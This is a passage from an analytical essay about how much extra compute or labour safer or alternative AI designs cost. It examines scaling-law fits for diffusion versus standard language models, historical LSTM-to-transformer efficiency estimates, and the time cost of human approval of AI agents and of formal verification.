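The scaling laws that Wang and colleagues fitted, with exact scoring, were

standard: L = 40.95·C^(−0.0618)

masked diffusion: L = 57.87·C^(−0.0659).

At 10²⁰ operations, the diffusion line gives a held-out loss of 2.78. The standard line reaches that loss at 7.9×10¹⁸ operations, so the multiplier is about 12.7, close to the 12.8 that Wang and colleagues got from the measured value. At 10²⁵ operations, the diffusion line gives a loss of 1.30, which the standard line reaches at 1.7×10²⁴, so the multiplier is about 6. Taken literally, the two fits imply that diffusion's disadvantage halves over these five orders of magnitude and disappears at about 4×10³⁶ operations.

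At that crossing point, both lines give a held-out loss of 0.22 nats. A model with that loss would be about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 1.25 equally likely tokens, and human writing is far less predictable than that. Well before the crossing, at 10²⁵ operations, the standard line already gives a loss of 1.17, below the floor of about 1.5 that best fits the measurements. Because the lines have no floor, the forecast of 6 compares the designs at a loss that both may be unable to reach.

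The forecast also depends on a difference of 0.0041 between two exponents. Each exponent comes from five compute budgets that span a factor of 17, while the extrapolation covers a factor of 100,000. The measured points scatter by about 0.2% around their fitted lines, which leaves an uncertainty of roughly 0.003 in the difference. Even if the scaling laws had the right form, this uncertainty means the multiplier at 10²⁵ could be anywhere from about 3 to 11.

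Other fits to similar models show different trends. With the old scoring, Wang and colleagues' exponents for the two designs are almost equal, and the multiplier would only fall from 17.8 to about 16. For Nie and colleagues' multiplier of 16, other researchers later read the underlying exponents from the plots as 0.0633 for the standard design and 0.0615 for diffusion. With those exponents, the multiplier would rise to 22.

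The choice of floor matters even more, and the five budgets did not determine it. The table gives Wang and colleagues' exponents for the standard design and for the encoder–decoder with blocks of 16. The encoder–decoder had a measured multiplier of 6.3 at 10²⁰ operations, which the last column extrapolates to 10²⁵.

| Assumed floor (nats) | Exponent, standard | Exponent, diffusion | Multiplier at 10²⁵ |
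|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0618 | 0.0634 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 0.115 | 0.108 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 0.147 | 0.131 | 22 |
| 1.8 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 49 |

The overhead shrinks slightly with no floor but grows almost eightfold with a floor of 1.8. This difference introduces an error of a factor of ten or more into the estimate, even though the researchers measured the multiplier carefully at the scale their budget allowed.

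Wang and colleagues ran one test outside the fitted range, at 3×10²⁰ operations. They reported that the gap persisted. For blocks of 16 it was 0.262 nats, close to the 0.257 predicted by the fits without a floor. But both designs' held-out losses were higher than predicted, and on a flattening curve the same gap in nats takes more compute to close. The standard design reaches the diffusion model's held-out loss at about 4.2×10¹⁹ operations, so the multiplier is about 7.1. That matches the prediction with a floor of 1.5, while the fits without a floor predicted 5.9. For blocks of 32, the multiplier rises from 7.8 to about 8.9. These results are weak evidence of a growing overhead because they come from only three model sizes per design and a single random seed, but they are better evidence than the extrapolation that makes the overhead shrink.

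### When the text runs out

These sweeps assume an unlimited supply of new text, so a design that gets 16 times the compute also gets more text. Prabhudesai and colleagues pointed out that the factor of 16 could therefore mean that diffusion needs more compute, more data or both. To separate the two, they trained 100 models of each design on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens, repeating the text up to 800 times.

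With 100 million tokens and a single pass, the autoregressive model was far ahead, with a held-out loss of 7.07 compared with 10.65 for diffusion. Its lowest loss was 3.71, after 50 passes, and more passes made it worse because it began to memorise the text. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. According to Prabhudesai and colleagues' fits, repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for about 4 passes with an autoregressive model and about 100 with diffusion. In this setting, no amount of compute would have let the autoregressive model match diffusion.

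They also fitted a rule for the compute C at which diffusion overtakes the standard design, given U tokens of text:

C ≈ 192·U^2.174

The rule gives a threshold of about 5×10¹⁹ operations for 100 million tokens. Ten times as much text raises the threshold by a factor of about 150. In a trial of the rule, a diffusion model with 2.3 billion parameters, trained for 130 passes on 500 million tokens, beat the best standard model on seven of nine tests.

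The rule is weak evidence about the largest models. For 10 trillion tokens it puts the crossover at 3.5×10³⁰ operations, or 35,000 times a training run of 10²⁶, but Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted it to amounts of text that differ only by a factor of four. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code and overtook a standard model with the same settings. That took roughly 1.5×10²² operations, about 70 times less than the rule predicts. The two comparisons are not equivalent, because this one used code instead of web text and 150 passes probably suited the standard model badly. But Ni and colleagues also found that the crossover comes earlier with larger models and later with better data, and the rule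 includes neither model size nor data quality.

Researchers also dispute whether diffusion itself causes the advantage. Hiding random tokens resembles *dropout*, an old technique that removes random parts of a network's input or signals during training to prevent memorising. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to this random hiding. It reports that standard models trained with dropout and weight decay, which keeps the weights small, can match or outperform diffusion models.

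Ni and colleagues found that adding noise helped standard models, but not enough to match diffusion models. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that neither dropping attention weights nor masking tokens helped. Training a standard model on each text in several shuffled orders, as well as from left to right, did help. With 16 orders, it came close to diffusion after 100 passes over the data. They concluded that training on many orders was the main cause of diffusion's advantage.

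These experiments used different kinds and strengths of noise, and Prabhudesai and colleagues tested theirs only on models with 140 million parameters, trained for 50 passes over the data. A better-tuned standard model might well move the crossover a long way or remove it. The result would then be another case of a weak baseline skewing the comparison, this time in favour of the alternative.

### What it would take to show a constant multiplier

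A developer might want evidence that diffusion's multiplier will grow less than twofold between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ operations. With exponents around 0.062, this means the diffusion exponent can be at most 0.0037 below the standard one. The scatter in Wang and colleagues' data leaves an uncertainty of about 0.003 in the difference, so even equal fitted exponents would barely meet that limit, and only if the floor were known. Spreading five compute budgets over four orders of magnitude instead of 1.2 would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.001 and make it much easier to see whether the lines bend towards a floor.

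Tuning has to be equally good at both ends of that range. Wang and colleagues, like Nie and colleagues, used one learning rate and one batch size throughout. Von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) criticised this practice in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* because they found that the best batch size for diffusion grows almost in proportion to the amount of text. If a fixed setting does no harm at the smallest budget but raises diffusion's held-out loss by 1% at the largest, the slope changes by about 0.0035. Extrapolated over five more orders of magnitude, that change alone would nearly double the estimated multiplier.

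Von Rütte and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size in 510 runs. They estimated a scaling exponent of 0.0496 for masked diffusion and 0.0522 for diffusion that uses random tokens, each with an uncertainty of about 0.0004 or less. These estimates are precise enough to show that the two kinds scale differently within the fitted range. They then trained a model with 10 billion parameters using 10²² operations, 50 times the largest budget in the fit, and the result was close to the prediction.

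But they trained no autoregressive models. They compared their results with DeepSeek's published trend, which was based on different text and a different tokenizer, and they noted that their scores were not directly comparable with autoregressive ones. The match suggests that diffusion may be competitive at that scale, but it does not provide a multiplier. Wang and colleagues trained both designs, but they did not do the tuning or report the intervals, and their largest run was only three times the size of the largest run used in the fit.

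One larger run of each design would add a lot of evidence for a moderate amount of compute. Yang and colleagues needed about 32 hours on eight of Nvidia's GB200 chips for a diffusion run of 10²⁰ operations. At the same speed, training a diffusion model and a standard model with 10²² operations each would take about 51,000 chip-hours in total, compared with the 136,000 GPU-hours that Wang and colleagues used for their sweep.

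## Accounting for past progress: from LSTMs to transformers

The diffusion experiments covered a few orders of magnitude of compute at most. Published results for older language models cover more than eight, and they include a case in which the alternative design won. Before 2017 the standard design for language models was the LSTM, which is *recurrent*, meaning that it reads a text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. The transformer, which compares tokens directly with one another, was the alternative that replaced it. Historians of AI have estimated how much compute this change saved, and two of their estimates differ by a factor of more than 50.

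### Fitting a trend to old papers

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected test results for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law with the date built in:

L = A·(N·e^(g·t))^(−α) + B·(D·e^(h·t))^(−β)

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens of training text and t the number of years since a reference date. A later model counts as if it had more parameters and text than it did, and g and h set how fast this advantage grows. By this fit, the compute needed to reach a given training loss halved about every 8.4 months.

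Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gave a gain of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive, and they found no gain as large as 10,000 times in their data. Small errors in the halving time also compound over nine years. Their 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months implies a gain of between 190 and 17 million times. The central estimate of 8.4 months gives about 7,400 times, while a gain of 22,000 times requires a halving every 7.5 months.

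Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that fitting published results gives a biased estimate, because the amount of compute developers use is correlated with how efficient their methods are. The fit can then attribute the effect of one to the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) says that Whitfill's correction could lower the estimate by about a factor of ten.

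The formula also assumes that an innovation helps small and large models by the same factor. Ho and colleagues tested this by letting the exponents change over time too, and judged the effect negligible because nearly all the progress in that version still came from g and h. But that version predicted the results of models left out of the fit as well as their preferred version did, with a mean squared error of 0.0486 for both, so the data give little basis for choosing between them.

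Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer gave a gain of 6.6 times over the other designs in their data at 10²² operations, and 7.2 times at 10²⁵. The 95% interval at 10²² runs from 3.2 to 28.

### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the historical gain by experiment. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a training loss of 5.3. Most components were worth little:

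- The modern activation function saved a factor of 1.17.
- The modern way of telling the network where each token stands in the text saved 1.44.
- Moving the normalisation step, which keeps signals at a steady size, saved 1.87.
- The AdamW optimiser saved 1.67 compared with a simpler one.
- The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from an LSTM to an early transformer, predicts that the modern transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured factor was 7.9. When the team restored the old versions of four components at once, the transformer needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although the separate results predicted 3.55 times.

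Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run much worse than it did in a Model T. The components had developed together, so removing just one does extra damage. The size of this effect is uncertain. These figures come from fitted curves, and when the team compared individual training runs instead, 1.33 became 2.7 and 7.9 became 5.9. Multiplication still overstated the combined gain, but the factor ranged from 1.3 to 3.7 across the four comparisons.

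The same mistake is easy to make with a safer design that can't use some standard techniques. Someone who looks up the gain from each missing technique and multiplies these gains together will probably overestimate the overhead, since the designers can adapt the remaining parts to one another.

The team could not easily test some other innovations at this scale, so it took rough values from the literature: 2 times for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, and 22,000 is about 290 times larger than that.

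### A gap that grew with compute

To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute of the modern transformer to reach a training loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At the compute typical of notable models in 2017, roughly 3×10¹⁸ operations according to their trend, they estimated the gap at about 77 times.

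The LSTM's overhead grows with scale. After subtracting an assumed loss floor of 1.9 nats, the fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the LSTM's compute multiplier rises about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The early transformer, with the four old components, had an exponent of 0.089, so nearly all the difference in slope came with the change of design. The later refinements mostly added a constant factor.

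If the two curves are extended to smaller amounts of compute, they cross at about 10¹³ operations, below which the LSTM would perform better. A researcher who had compared the designs on tiny models could have dismissed the transformer or judged it a modest improvement.

Extended upwards to the compute of 2023, which the team put at 1.3×10²² operations, the curves give a total gain of about 3,360 times:

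| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the gain on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division of compute between model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The three gains multiply, so their logarithms add. The first two changes, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of that sum. The remaining difference from 22,000 is a factor of 6.5.

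The estimate of 352 for the change from LSTM to transformer is 53 times the 6.6 that Ho and colleagues got at nearly the same compute. Their comparison group included some designs other than LSTMs, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Gundlach and colleagues credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate of 60 for this change, but that is probably the 61 that Ho and colleagues quoted from an older study of machine translation.

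### How far the LSTM curve stretches

The estimate of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, using about 10¹⁷ operations. The team fitted only results above 10¹⁶ operations, so the LSTM's curve is based on data spanning about one order of magnitude in compute. To match a well-proportioned transformer trained with 1.3×10²² operations, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as many, or 1.7×10²⁵. That is 170 million times the compute of the largest LSTM. Even the 29-fold gap seems to lie slightly outside the data, because the published fit implies that an LSTM needs about 8×10¹⁷ operations to reach a training loss of 4.4.

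Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total gain with the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations. The gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, compared with 3,360 for the original gap. Either end of that range is compatible with Ho and colleagues' wide interval, so the rough agreement between the two histories is weak support for both. Scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain throughout the range.

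The LSTM had some handicaps. It had one layer at every size, while the transformers got deeper as they got wider, up to 16 layers. The team tried two layers, which gave worse results at every size and a lower exponent, but that doesn't show how a well-designed deep LSTM would perform with a thousand times the compute. The training signal reached back only 32 tokens in the LSTM but up to 128 in the transformer. On the other hand, texts of 128 tokens are short, and transformers may gain more from longer ones.

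A less obvious problem is that the vocabulary table takes up most of the largest LSTM. With 50,257 possible tokens and a width of 384, the table accounts for 19.3 million of the model's 20.5 million parameters. The recurrent part, which distinguishes an LSTM, accounts for only 6%. In the largest transformer, the vocabulary table takes up less than half of the parameters. A fit to such small models may be a poor guide to how the recurrent part scales.

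Tuning could matter as much as design. In 2017, LSTM builders recommended dropout to prevent memorising because they trained on small collections of text. When Gundlach and colleagues turned it off in a small LSTM, held-out loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9, which on their fitted curve is equivalent to using about eight times the compute. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and acknowledged that thorough tuning at every size could narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers or change its slope.

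The assumed loss floor of 1.9 is a smaller worry for the total, which changed little when the team tried values from 1.6 to 2.2. But they used the same floor for both designs, and the runs ended at training losses of about 4 or more, too far above it to rule out a slightly higher floor for the LSTM. In that case, the LSTM could not reach the transformer's lowest possible loss with any amount of compute.

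### Recurrence with modern parts

Earlier evidence on whether a design can change the exponent is mixed. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that exponents hardly changed between designs, and some theorists argue that exponents depend mainly on the data. But Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that, among models that process speech sounds, transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

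A newer recurrent design, the *xLSTM*, makes it doubtful that recurrence caused the LSTM's growing overhead. The xLSTM keeps a fixed-size memory, but it can process a training text in parallel and alternates its recurrent layers with the ordinary feed-forward layers of a transformer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with transformers in 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5×10²² operations. The xLSTM reached a lower training loss at every compute budget.

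Beck and colleagues measured nearly equal exponents for the transformer and the xLSTM. They were 0.050 and 0.047 with 22 tokens of text per parameter, and 0.047 and 0.046 with 110 tokens. Taken literally, these exponents mean that over five orders of magnitude of compute, the xLSTM's lead shrinks by half in the first case and by about a fifth in the second. The exponents for the old LSTM and the modern transformer imply that their gap grows 87-fold over the same range. The two studies treat the floor differently, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is very large.

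The xLSTM leads partly because the compute its recurrent layers need grows in proportion to a text's length, while the compute attention needs grows with the square of the length. At equal compute, an xLSTM can therefore be larger than a transformer, and its lead widens with longer texts. Beck and colleagues used 8,192 tokens for most runs. A single multiplier for this design would apply only at a particular text length and level of performance.

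These results warrant some caution because several members of the team work at NXAI, which develops the xLSTM. The team trained both designs with a recipe adapted from an earlier xLSTM's, which may not be the best for transformers. They measured training loss and running speed, but not performance on practical tasks. Still, anyone who had assumed that all recurrent models share the LSTM's overhead would have predicted that a 7-billion-parameter recurrent model would be hopeless.

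### Dividing compute between model size and text

The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between model size and training text, rather than in the model's design. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws that favoured larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study concluded in 2022 that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times.

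Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the older rule wastes if the Chinchilla law is correct. These are its values at five scales:

| Compute used | Compute needed under the Chinchilla rule | Factor wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 9×10¹⁷ | 1.07 |
| 10¹⁹ | 9.9×10¹⁸ | 1.01 |
| 10²⁰ | 8×10¹⁹ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3×10²¹ | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 6×10²² | 18 |

Near 10¹⁹ operations, both rules recommend almost the same model, so an experiment at that scale could not show which was right. At larger scales, following the wrong rule wastes compute by a factor that grows without limit.

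Later researchers traced the error to the small runs behind the 2020 rule. Kaplan and colleagues had left the vocabulary table out of their parameter counts, which matters most in small models. They had also kept the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, at a constant length, so it took up a larger share of short runs. The best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73 under the 2020 rule and about 0.5 under the Chinchilla rule. The estimated exponent still depends on tuning. Beck and colleagues got 0.575 for transformers, and explained that fully matching Chinchilla would have required tuning the learning rate, the batch size and an optimiser setting separately for each model size.

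Developers may have wasted less than the formula implies. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on about 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5×10²⁴ operations. The formula gives a factor of 26 at that scale, but a developer who followed the 2020 rule exactly would have trained a model four times larger than PaLM on less than a quarter of the text. Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of 4 for models of PaLM's scale.

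Such a rule can also distort comparisons between designs. If a developer divides compute in the way that suits the standard design, an alternative that works best with a different split will seem to fall further behind as it grows, even if its real overhead is constant.

### Progress compared with what?

When an overhead depends on scale, the rate of progress depends on the model chosen as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its rate of progress relative to them is zero.

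The 63% comes entirely from growing compute budgets. The compute used for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and the LSTM's disadvantage grows with it, even if nobody invents anything. On a plot of efficiency against time, this looks like a steady stream of discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ operations, all the progress since the LSTM has improved efficiency by a factor of only about 20.

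An alternative design can therefore become 100 times more efficient in five years without becoming more competitive. Its competitiveness depends on how efficient it is compared with the current standard design at the scale where people would use it.

### Guessing how much compute others used

All these histories depend on how much compute past models used. Ho and colleagues could mostly calculate it, because they chose models with published sizes and amounts of training text. Laboratories now usually keep these figures secret, so outsiders have to estimate them.

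Some of those estimates have been too high. In December 2026 Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of training losses. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

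If outsiders overestimate the compute of a standard model, they make its rivals look too competitive. Suppose an alternative design matches a secret model with 2×10²⁶ operations, and outsiders believe the secret model took 10²⁶. They will put the alternative's multiplier at 2, but if the secret model actually took 2×10²⁵, the multiplier is 10. The developer of the secret model will also look five times less efficient than it is.

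When the compute estimates for two models are too high by the same factor, the ratio between them is still correct. An error that grows over time is worse, because it changes the slope of the fitted scaling law. Suppose a laboratory increases its compute tenfold and its training loss falls by 13%, which implies an exponent of 0.06. Outsiders who believe the increase was a hundredfold will calculate an exponent of 0.03 and convert a 5% gap in training loss into a compute multiplier of 5.1, when the correct figure is 2.3.

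Anthropic's disclosure is too imprecise to correct earlier estimates. It gives an upper limit for most of one year's models, some of which used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that it is also consistent with the largest Claude models having used more.

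## Overheads observed in deployed systems

AI companies keep most of their compute figures secret, but in 2025 and 2026 they published a lot about how their own staff work with AI agents. Gwern had predicted that human approval would become a bigger handicap as models got faster. People now delegate enough work to agents that we can look for signs of this.

### How much work people delegate

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research teams used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. If an agent-workday is as long as a human one, each hour of agent work took at most 19 minutes of human attention, even if the researchers supervised all day. Pausing the agents during every review would then lengthen their work by at most a third. The delay could be longer because agents may have to wait overnight for an answer.

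People don't approve every step that AI research agents take. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

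Suppose a person needs three hours for such a task and, in the worst case, has to redo every task the agent can't finish alone. At a 46% success rate, redoing the failures takes an average of 97 minutes per task, so delegation saves time if checking the agent's work takes less than 83 minutes per task. The limit is 142 minutes at a 79% success rate and 45 minutes at 25%. But very little of this checking is an overhead of tool AI compared with agent AI, because few companies would accept unchecked work from an agent at these failure rates.

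A figure from Google DeepMind is hard to interpret for a similar reason. In October 2026, about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The figure doesn't show how much time people spent on those changes. Out of every 100 changes, 88 would need a person, which adds up to about three hours of human work at two minutes each, or 176 hours at two hours each. Where the AI needed the help, an agent working alone would also have produced worse code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* describes a complex code migration that agents and developers completed together six times faster than a year earlier. People can evidently stay involved without preventing a large gain, but nobody timed the agents on the same migration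 without the developers.

Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. It had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. An engineer working eight hours on one of those days would be directing and approving work more than three times as fast as doing it by hand. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

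If approval were already a severe bottleneck, better agents would hardly speed up a laboratory's research. The evidence on whether they do speed it up is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. A month later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

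METR spent 11 weeks studying the same question at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even an exact doubling would not show how much time approval takes, because the remaining half of the original time could be spent on people reading, computers running or anything else.

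### A randomised trial

METR also ran an experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), in which 16 developers did 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, so the developers' forecast of their time with AI was too low by a factor of about 1.6.

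METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective.

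A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out a few tasks. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer submits eight five-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4%, and holds back one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. The trial would show a saving of 4%, but the saving across all nine tasks would be 33%. For this reason, METR thought its estimates were probably a lower bound.

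Developers who worked with several agents at once also found it hard to report how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while the agent ran. A study of approval overhead therefore has to record both how long a task waits for review and how much of the developer's attention it takes, since a task that waits an hour may take only five minutes of attention.

Both trials compared a person using AI with a person working alone. Neither included an agent working alone, so neither tested whether an agent is better than a tool, which is what Gwern and Karnofsky disagreed about. Nobody has yet run the same work at scale both with and without human approval.

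### Eleven days for Fermat's Last Theorem

Some large projects have come close to running without approval. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

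If a person had spent five minutes approving each of those theorems, the reviews would have taken about 2,460 hours, or 14 months of full-time work for one reviewer. Keeping up with the agents would have required 28 reviewers working eight hours a day for all 11 days. This example shows, at a realistic scale, the growing overhead that Amdahl's law predicts. Anthropic avoided it because Lean checked the proofs instead. People only had to check that the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched what Fermat meant, and that statement involves only whole numbers and powers.

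Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had been working on a formal proof since 2024. Comparing their years with Claude's 11 days doesn't measure how much time human involvement adds, because the people in that project wrote proofs as well as approving them. Claude also started after mathematicians had spent two decades developing methods for encoding such a proof.

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. A program can't certify that a company has chosen the right product or that a research direction is promising, and OpenAI's researchers still make those decisions themselves. The overhead of approval therefore probably varies far more between kinds of work than between models.

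### Formally verified software

Software engineers have used proof checkers for decades, and *formally verified* software, which comes with a mathematical proof about how it behaves, is an alternative design. Gavran (2026) recalls in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that people long considered formal verification useful in very niche cases at best. Proving a program correct could easily take more than ten times as much human work as writing it.

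The usual example of the overhead of formal verification is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, an expert verified fewer than two lines of code per working day.

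In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs by Claude for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A *fuzz test* feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

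| | seL4 | Claude's proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | one kernel | 239 test programs built from 123 libraries |
| What the proof guarantees | the code does what its specification requires | the program ends normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion |
| Main conditions | the compiler and the hardware work correctly | inputs under 64 MB, in a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux |
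| Length of the proof | 200,000 lines | about 180 million lines |
| Who wrote it | experts, in 20 person-years | Claude |

A library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle without crashing would satisfy the second guarantee but not the first. Each of Claude's proofs also covers only what its test program does with a library, so another program could still crash the same library by calling it differently. But Claude's proofs apply to the compiled code, so a faulty compiler can't undermine them the way it could have undermined the original proof for seL4.

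Anthropic also saved labour on specifications, the exact statements of what a program should do, by automatically converting existing fuzz tests into them. This works because "doesn't crash" means the same thing for every program. One of Claude's proofs did come closer to the seL4 result, by showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard. Dividing 20 person-years by 123 libraries would therefore greatly overstate how much less labour verification now takes. The labour needed for a memory-safety proof has clearly fallen sharply, but these results provide much less evidence about the labour needed to prove a whole kernel correct.

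### When the labour becomes cheap

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that proofs suit language models well because a checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again, so nobody has to read the 180 million lines. People do have to read the specification, and much of the remaining labour goes into that. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, writing the definitions and theorem statements was the main human bottleneck, mostly because Claude's versions were too untidy for a person to audit. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise put the bottleneck in specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but Succinct's experience supports it.

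To see how automation affects the overhead, suppose that writing a program takes 1 unit of labour and verifying it takes 10, with 9 for the proof and 1 for the specification. AI then cuts the labour needed for some of this work by a factor of 100.

| What becomes 100 times cheaper | Unverified program | Verified program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Proofs | 1 | 2.09 | 2.1 |
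| Proofs and programming | 0.01 | 1.10 | 110 |
| Proofs and programming, with 1 unit of human review for unverified code | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.1 |

In the third row, verification costs a tenth of what it did at the start, but the overhead is ten times larger because the cost of the standard design has fallen even more. In the fourth row, the overhead almost disappears. Which row applies depends on whether people are willing to run AI-written code that nobody has read. Kleppmann would rather have a proof than a human review. Someone who estimated the overhead at 11 in 2020 and expected it to last would have been too low by a factor of ten in the third row and too high by a factor of ten in the fourth.

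Overheads in other alternative designs may also be temporary if they consist of expert labour. AI systems could plausibly take over most of the work of interpreting circuits in Gao and colleagues' sparse language models, especially if a program can test each explanation. But automating this work wouldn't reduce the extra compute that those models need.

Leike described a milder case in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Preparing GPT-3 for release as an instruction-following model took about nine months, but by 2022 OpenAI could do the same job within three by reusing data and code. He warned against extrapolating this speedup, because more capable models will need new techniques, and the infrastructure for those has to be built from scratch.

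### How much overhead a market will bear

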